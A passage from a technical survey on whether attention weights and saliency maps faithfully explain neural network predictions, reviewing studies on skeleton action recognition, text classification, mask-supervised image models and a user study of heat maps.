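One can move the joints slightly instead of changing the network. In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) shifted joints by 2.5 cm in random directions. Kinect's error is between 1 and 7 cm, so the altered recordings should resemble the network's normal input. They object to masking joints, the method an earlier study used, because it can distort the skeletons that such networks learn from.

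Their main measure is the average change in the predicted probability when the $k$ top-ranked joints move:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(X) - f(X')\big|$$

A faithful ranking should give a high value on the first measure, which moves the top-ranked joints, and a low value on the second, PGU, which moves the other joints. The team ranked joints by class activation maps, by Grad-CAM and at random. They tested one action that the network recognised almost perfectly (jumping up, 275 of 276 clips correct) and one that it often missed (writing, 174 of 272 correct).

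For the action "writing", random rankings scored better than the two explanation methods on PGI at every distance except 80 cm, but the explanation methods scored better on PGU, as they should. For "jumping up", all three rankings had similar PGI at small distances. Random rankings did better at larger distances, until the joints had moved so far that the data no longer resembled a person, and then the explanation methods did better. Which rankings scored better therefore depended on the action, the measure and the distance. Pellano and colleagues conclude that faithfulness may be an unreliable metric for this network.

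It is hard to tell whether the explanations or the test failed, because the predicted probabilities hardly changed, leaving little for any ranking to explain. Other skeleton networks are similarly robust. On a different dataset, the 2017 network of Liu and colleagues was 100% accurate without noise, 98.5% with random noise of 2 cm on every coordinate, and 92.7% with 12 cm. A displacement small enough to be realistic may be too small to reveal what a network relies on.

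The design of the displacement also limits the test. Each joint moves by the same amount $d$ in every frame, so its velocity stays exactly the same:

$$(x_{t+1} + d) - (x_t + d) = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

The network has three input branches, for positions, velocities and bones. The velocity branch received unaltered data, so if the network recognised jumping mainly from the speed of the movement, the test could not have detected this. The joints also moved independently, which could lengthen the bone between neighbouring joints by up to 5 cm.

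Pellano and colleagues found that a different measure, stability, was more dependable. Stability measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and both methods did better on it than random scores. Stability is desirable, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. An explanation that gave every joint the same score in every clip would be perfectly stable, but it wouldn't show which joints mattered to the prediction.

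### A test for joint and frame weights

These difficulties suggest that a test of learned attention in a skeleton network should first check whether the trained network depends on its attention weights at all. The researcher replaces the weights with equal ones, without retraining, and separately shuffles the original weights among the joints. In a model like that of Song and colleagues (2016), equal weights means 1/25 for each joint. A weight of 1 would make the coordinates, on average, 25 times larger than they were in training. Frame weights have no fixed total in that kind of model, so each frame should get the clip's mean weight.

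The uniform-attention baseline then shows how much accuracy learned attention adds. The researcher should train both kinds of network with several random seeds and compare the attention maps as well as the accuracies. Otherwise, a gain of half a point could be due to chance, and another training run might have highlighted the other arm.

The next step is ranked removal. Because neighbouring joints are redundant, it makes sense to remove whole limbs and whole stretches of time, in order of their total weight. Limbs with more joints tend to have more weight, so the random comparison should use connected groups of the same size. Comparing against a ranking by amount of movement is even more important. That ranking needs no network, and in the 2026 study of moving point clouds it did about as well as raw attention. If it does as well on skeletons, the attention map adds little to what anyone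 can see in the recording. The researcher should report each action separately and try several numbers of joints, since the action and the number of joints both changed the result in the studies above.

Removal requires a replacement pose that a body could take. One way is to change the direction of a bone and leave its length alone:

$$x_{\text{wrist}} = x_{\text{elbow}} + \ell\,u$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the forearm and the unit vector $u$ is its direction. If the researcher takes $u$ frame by frame from a clip of another action, the arm keeps its proportions and moves at a natural speed. To replace a stretch of time, the researcher can interpolate smoothly between the poses before and after it. Cutting the stretch out can produce impossible movement. If the hand is 30 cm further along after the cut, at 30 frames per second it appears to travel at 9 metres per second.

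An arm from a drinking clip is evidence of drinking, so the researcher should use arms from several different actions. As a control, the researcher can also swap the same arm between two clips of the same action. The prediction should hardly change. If it changes substantially, the swap itself disrupts the network.

The test needs two versions for frame weights. In the hypothetical kicking example, setting frame 3's weight to zero lowers the lead by 0.7, but replacing the pose in frame 3 and rerunning the network could lower it by 3.9. The difference measures how much of that frame's evidence reaches the output through later frames.

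Finally, the researcher can train separate networks on the arms, the legs or the torso alone. This measures how much information each region contains, which may differ from how much the full network uses. The methods are likely to disagree about the torso. It leans when someone throws, so a network that receives only the torso might recognise throwing fairly well. Replacing the torso's movement in the full network's input might change the prediction little, because the arm contains the same evidence. The gradient at the torso could still be large if the network computes other joints' positions relative to it. All three results could be correct, but only the replacement test would show whether the full network needed the torso for its prediction.

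None of the skeleton studies described here applies these steps to learned joint and frame weights. The attention papers compare accuracy with and without the attention module and show maps for a few clips. The studies that perturb joints in order of importance rank those joints by SHAP, class activation maps or Grad-CAM.

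## Can training make attention weights more faithful?

Training can make a network depend more on its attention weights, and it can move those weights onto words or image regions that people consider relevant. Neither change guarantees that the weights rank inputs by their influence on the prediction. In one of the clearest successes, a small sentiment study from 2019, the same training worked on one dataset but failed on the other.

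### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

A classifier needs only the right label, so nothing in ordinary training makes the hidden state at "dull" keep its information about "dull". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that this was why attention had failed the earlier tests. They used the same kind of recurrent model as Jain and Wallace and added a penalty on the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $x_t$ of its own word:

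$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - x_t\rVert^2$$

A larger $\delta$ ties the two more tightly. Another version also trained the encoder to predict randomly hidden words from their context, as in BERT's training.

They then put shuffled or equal weights into the trained network without retraining it. The table shows F1 (in percent) for additive attention and the points lost after each change.

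| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Shuffled, ordinary | Shuffled, tied | Equal, ordinary | Equal, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | −5.0 | −18.0 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | −3.9 | −14.6 | −2.3 | −3.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | −14.1 | −43.2 | −9.8 | −39.7 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | −13.4 | −43.3 | −10.0 | −56.2 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | −22.4 | −27.6 | −21.6 | −31.4 |

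Tying lowered F1 by about a point at most and made the network far more sensitive to its attention weights. The sensitivity increased because tying changed the value effects. Tutek and Šnajder computed the probability that the classifier would give if all the weight were on a single word. In the ordinary model for AG News, this probability averaged 0.887 over all the words, so almost any word would have produced the same confident label. Tying reduced the average to 0.615, which means most words had moved towards the neutral value of 0.5 and only a few could still support a confident prediction.

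Some of the losses in the table probably exaggerate the effect. With equal weights, the tied IMDb model's F1 fell to 30.9, although classifying every review as positive would score about 67. The network must therefore have classified most reviews as negative. When most words are nearly neutral, averaging them brings every score close to the decision boundary, where a small offset can push nearly all the texts to the same side. With dot-product attention, the tied Anemia model's F1 fell from 91.0 to 0, so it identified no positive cases correctly.

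Giving the classifier the word's embedding did not have the same effect. When Tutek and Šnajder appended the embedding to each hidden state, shuffling the weights on SST lowered the score by 4.7 points, about the same as in the ordinary model. Adding the embedding to the hidden state instead of appending it gave similar results, even though it raised the estimated information that the state shared with its word from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than tying did (4.9). Evidently, a hidden state can contain information about its word that the classifier doesn't use.

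These tests show that the network depends on its weights, but not that each weight matches its word's influence. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful weighting as one that favours the words a human would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. They call their remedy "by no means foolproof". In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling lowered the tied IMDb model's score by 21.3 points instead of 43.3, so the benefit may shrink in deeper networks.

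### Hidden states that differ, and weights that reach zero

Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) worked on the related problem of hidden states that resemble one another. Their remedy, as described in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021), changes the recurrent encoder to reduce the information repeated across words. This should make the score depend more on where the weight falls. But different states can still have equal value effects if their difference is at right angles to the classifier's parameters $\theta$. States can also differ without each representing the word at its own position. If the encoder stored "dull" at the position of "was" and "was" at the position of "dull", the two states would be distinct, but the heat map would still highlight the wrong word.

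Sparse attention changes the weights themselves. A softmax gives every item some weight, but other functions can give exact zeros. Sparsemax, for example, chooses the set of weights that lies closest to the attention scores:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p}\,\lVert p - e\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } p_t \ge 0,\ \sum_t p_t = 1$$

If the words in "the film was dull" have attention scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, softmax gives "dull" a weight of 0.81 and spreads the rest over the other words. Sparsemax gives "dull" a weight of 1 and the others 0. The sparsemax weights are easier to read, and a zero guarantees that the hidden state at that position contributes nothing to the weighted sum.

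The objection to sparse attention is that a word can still influence the prediction when its hidden state gets zero weight, because other hidden states may also carry information about it. In the earlier example, the state at "was" consists of 20% "was" and 80% "dull". If sparse attention puts all its weight on "was", the map excludes "dull", although "dull" supplies 80% of what the classifier receives. A softmax map would at least have given "dull" some weight. Sparse weights select inputs only if each hidden state mostly describes its own input, so sparsity would have to be combined with something like tying.

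A stricter design first chooses a snippet of the text and lets the classifier read only that snippet. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite examples including a 2020 model by Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who wrote the two opposing 2019 papers. Words outside the snippet can't reach the classifier through its hidden states. They can still influence the prediction if the component that picks the snippet reads the whole text, because its choice may depend on them.

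### A learned factor for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras themselves left the encoder alone and added information about the task. Their method, TaSc, learns a factor $r_t$ for each word in the vocabulary, which is the same wherever the word occurs, and multiplies it into the weighted sum. With a linear classifier, the score becomes

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\, r_t\, u_t, \qquad r_t = w_t\sum_{d} x_{t,d}$$

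where $w_t$ is a learned number for the word and $x_{t,d}$ are the components of its embedding. This is the simplest of three versions. The idea comes from bag-of-words models, in which every word has one fixed weight that anyone can look up.

They tested it with five encoders, including BERT, on five text datasets. They removed words from the input in order of claimed importance, then measured how often removing the top word changed the predicted label and what share of the words they had to remove before the label changed. The table gives averages for the simplest version.

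| Ranking | Attention | Label changed by top word, ordinary | With TaSc | Share removed, ordinary | With TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Additive | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Weight | Dot-product | 5.4% | 4.3% | 60% | 52% |
| Weight × gradient | Additive | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |
| Weight × gradient | Dot-product | 8.2% | 11.8% | 41% | 21% |

Most of the gain appears only when words are ranked by each weight multiplied by its gradient. When they are ranked by raw weight, the top word changed the label less often than before. This is expected from the formula, because the model now multiplies each hidden state by $\alpha_t r_t$, and a heat map of $\alpha_t$ omits $r_t$. The gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $r_t u_t, which includes both the new factor and the value effect. TaSc may therefore have improved an explanation based on attention while making the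 usual heat map slightly worse.

Part of the gain could also come from TaSc making the network's labels easier to change. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that TaSc usually also reduced the number of removals needed for explanations that don't use attention, such as leaving out one word at a time. Their main results don't include removing words in random order, which would have shown how much easier the labels had become to change. They found that weight times gradient did better than three other methods in 40 of 50 cases, but only the network it explained had TaSc. Still, the improvement on hospital discharge summaries is large. The number of words they had to remove fell from about 220 to 44, in summaries that average 2,180 words.

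A more recent proposal multiplies the weights by a factor that depends on the question as well as the item. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, apply a learned gate $g_{ij}$, between 0.05 and 1, to each weighted value vector, and do not rescale the results:

$$h_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

On HotpotQA, the gates averaged 0.89 for passages that supported the answer and about 0.5 for distracting ones, but the model still selected an unsupported passage in 22.2% of cases, down from 22.7%. Yu and Ha aim to control predictions rather than explain them, and gate values alone don't test faithfulness. But their design makes raw weights harder to interpret, because a passage with a weight of 0.5 and a gate of 0.1 passes on less than one with a weight of 0.1 and a gate of 0.9. Multiplying the weight by the gate still leaves out the value vector.

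### Training attention to match human annotations

If attention highlights the wrong words, the network can be trained to attend to the right ones, but the new weights may still not reflect which words it uses. Tutek and Šnajder point to work by Pruthi and colleagues (2019), who used an added loss to steer attention away from chosen words while the model kept its accuracy. If training can move the weights off words a model uses, it can presumably also move them onto words the model doesn't use.

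Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, tested for both outcomes. Their model receives a sentence and two marked phrases, and predicts how the first party feels about the second or affects it. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the annotators had marked "hurt" as the reason for the label. The added loss compares the learned weights $\alpha$ with a target $A$ that divides the weight equally among the marked words:

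$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + 0.3\;\text{KL}(A\,\|\,\alpha)$$

This raised accuracy or F1 by 4.9 to 8.3 points on the four tasks they defined. To test faithfulness, they used leave-one-out, replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token to find the most influential one. They then checked the words in descending order of attention weight, and recorded how many they had to check to reach that word and how much weight the words above it held. Lower numbers are better for both.

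On a corpus of sentences about who benefits or harms whom, the method cut the number of words to check from 8.46 to 2.02 for correct predictions, and the weight above the most influential word from 0.78 to 0.10. With only 100 annotated sentences, the figures were 2.06 and 0.12. The results were nearly as good for wrong predictions (2.68 words and 0.16), which matters because people often want those explained.

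On the second corpus, MPQA, training made the heat maps more convincing but not faithful. Crowd workers compared the two models' maps on sentences that both had classified correctly. They judged the trained attention sensible in 93.3% of about 700 evaluations and the ordinary attention in 87.9%. They also preferred the trained version almost twice as often (34.7% against 18.0%, with the rest draws). Yet searching the words in order of trained attention took an average of 16.98 words to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the weight. Zhong and colleagues put that share at 0.5 for a random baseline, so by this measure the trained attention did worse than chance.

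That baseline is too strict. It applies to checking the words in random order, not to using attention weights that are unrelated to influence. Suppose the weights are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, and the most influential word is equally likely to be any of the four. The total weight on higher-weighted words is then 0, 0.81, 0.92 or 0.92, which averages 0.66. A value of 0.688 could therefore come from concentrated weights that are unrelated to influence, and doesn't necessarily mean that attention avoids the influential words. Either way, the trained weights were a poor guide to influence. Zhong and colleagues give no corresponding figures for untrained attention on MPQA, so the training may have improved faithfulness there, reduced it or left it unchanged.

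Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference between the corpora. The marked phrases averaged fewer than two words in the first corpus and more than four in MPQA. In "dissatisfaction over the Taiwan issue", annotators marked both "dissatisfaction" and "over", and the loss pushed the model to weight them equally, although it may need only the first. If this is right, annotators should mark the smallest set of words that determines the label. Zhong and colleagues did not test the idea by shortening the MPQA annotations. They expect the method to suit tasks in which a few words determine the answer.

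### Two results with image masks

For images, the human annotation is usually a mask marking which pixels belong to the object. Two 2026 studies trained networks to concentrate their maps inside such masks, then removed the areas the maps highlighted. They appear to reach opposite conclusions. Both studies call their maps attention, but neither supervised raw attention weights.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, used Grad-CAM, which also works for networks without attention layers. Their loss compares the map's average value inside the mask with its average outside:

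$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,(\text{mean}_{\text{outside}} - \text{mean}_{\text{inside}})$$

Six architectures were trained on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. The maps changed a great deal. For one network on the pet photographs, the overlap between map and mask (their intersection divided by their union) rose from 10.8% to 67.2%. Accuracy rose in most of the 18 combinations of network and dataset.

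The deletion test set pixels to zero in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve. The area was 39% smaller than for networks whose maps had been guided by CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but only 13.6% smaller than for ordinary networks with no such guidance. These figures suggest that the area for the CLIP-guided networks was about 40% larger than for the ordinary ones, so the 39% mostly reflects the CLIP-guided networks' poor performance on this test. In the insertion test, the area was 35.3% larger than with CLIP guidance and 6.4% larger than without any guidance.

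Even the smaller figures are hard to interpret, because the test removed pixels from each network's input according to that network's own map. A supervised network might lose confidence faster because its map is more accurate, or because black pixels disrupt it more. Removing random pixels from each network's input would help separate the two explanations, but Hundal and colleagues report no such control.

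*CanopyFormer* (Fernando, Ginige and colleagues, 2026) did include controls. Its network, a small transformer called SegFormer-B0, marks which pixels of an aerial photograph show forest. Training penalised the squared difference between a slightly blurred forest mask and a map computed by gradient-weighted rollout in the last stage of the encoder. The share of the forest that the map covered rose 22-fold, from 0.033 to 0.748, while the Dice score, a measure of segmentation accuracy, fell from 0.874 to 0.858. On a second dataset, coverage rose 28-fold.

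The size of this gain is partly due to how poor the original maps were. In a published example, the ordinary network's map has one bright spot in a corner. Fernando and colleagues rescale each map to its own maximum and keep only the values above a threshold, so a single bright spot can push the rest of the map below the threshold.

They then divided each image into 64 patches, replaced the most highlighted ones, and measured the fall in the total forest probability. Replacing a quarter of the patches this way lowered the probability by 12.1%, compared with 33.0% for random patches. Replacing the patches with the most forest had an effect in between. Replacing the highlighted patches had the smallest effect at every number of patches tested, whether the replacement was the average colour or a blurred copy. In the ordinary network, replacing the patches highlighted by the map lowered the probability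 about as much as replacing random ones. Fernando and colleagues conclude that supervision improved alignment but not faithfulness.

| | CAMAL | CanopyFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the pet, flower or type of ultrasound finding | Mark the forest in an aerial photograph |
| Map | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout |
| Replacement for removed areas | Zeros | Average colour or blurred copy |
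| Comparison | Other networks, each with its own map | Other orders of removal in the same network |
| Repetition | Ten training splits per setting | One training run for the deletion test |

The results need not conflict. A photograph of a cat usually has one cat in it, so a map that covers the cat covers most of the evidence, and removing the cat should reduce confidence. Fernando and colleagues suggest, but call untested, that redundancy explains their result, since their map covers the interior of the forest, where neighbouring patches of similar trees support the same prediction.

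Some arithmetic is consistent with this explanation. Forest covers 61% of the average image, so a quarter of the image, if fully forested, would hold about 41% of the forest. A fall of only 12.1% suggests that the network still predicted forest in much of the removed area. It may have filled the gap from the surroundings, or the replacement colour may look like forest because it is the average of a mostly wooded picture. Random patches are also scattered, so they disturb more boundaries than a compact block does. Comparing the highlighted patches with random compact blocks of the same size would show whether the arrangement of the patches explains the difference.

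Comparing orders of removal within one network is the better of the two tests of a map. Fernando and colleagues concede that their study used a single training run and that another measure could rank the maps differently. Without the same control, Hundal and colleagues' result shows only that confidence falls somewhat faster in networks trained with masks, not that the maps mark the pixels that matter most.

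### Do heat maps help people judge a model?

A faithful heat map would be most useful to someone who has to decide when to rely on a network. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heat maps help with this decision. They randomly assigned 180 people from a university's psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision, to nine groups. All the groups saw a network's predictions for photographs of birds. One group saw only the predictions. Five also saw heat maps, made by a different method for each group, and three also saw other kinds of explanation, such as which concepts had mattered or what change to the image would have changed the prediction.

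The participants then predicted on which images the network would be right. Akula and Zhu calculated the share of the network's correct answers that people expected to be correct, and the share of its errors that they expected to be errors. Their measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. This is a sensible choice because someone who trusts every answer (100% and 0%) gets about the same total as someone who flips a coin (about 50% and 50%).

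None of the five heat-map groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. Explanations by concepts and by changes to the image did significantly better than the heat maps. Participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. In a further test, participants saw predictions from three networks of different quality and rated how reliable each network was. The heat maps again gave no advantage over seeing the predictions alone.

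The title claims more than this design can support. The network, VGG-16, has no attention weights, and the five maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME and similar methods. Akula and Zhu call all of these attention. They chose image classification because earlier studies had found that such maps agree with feature importance there, but they did not check this for their own network. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The results give reason to doubt that a heat map, even an accurate one, helps untrained users predict a network's mistakes, but they can't show whether attention weights are faithful.
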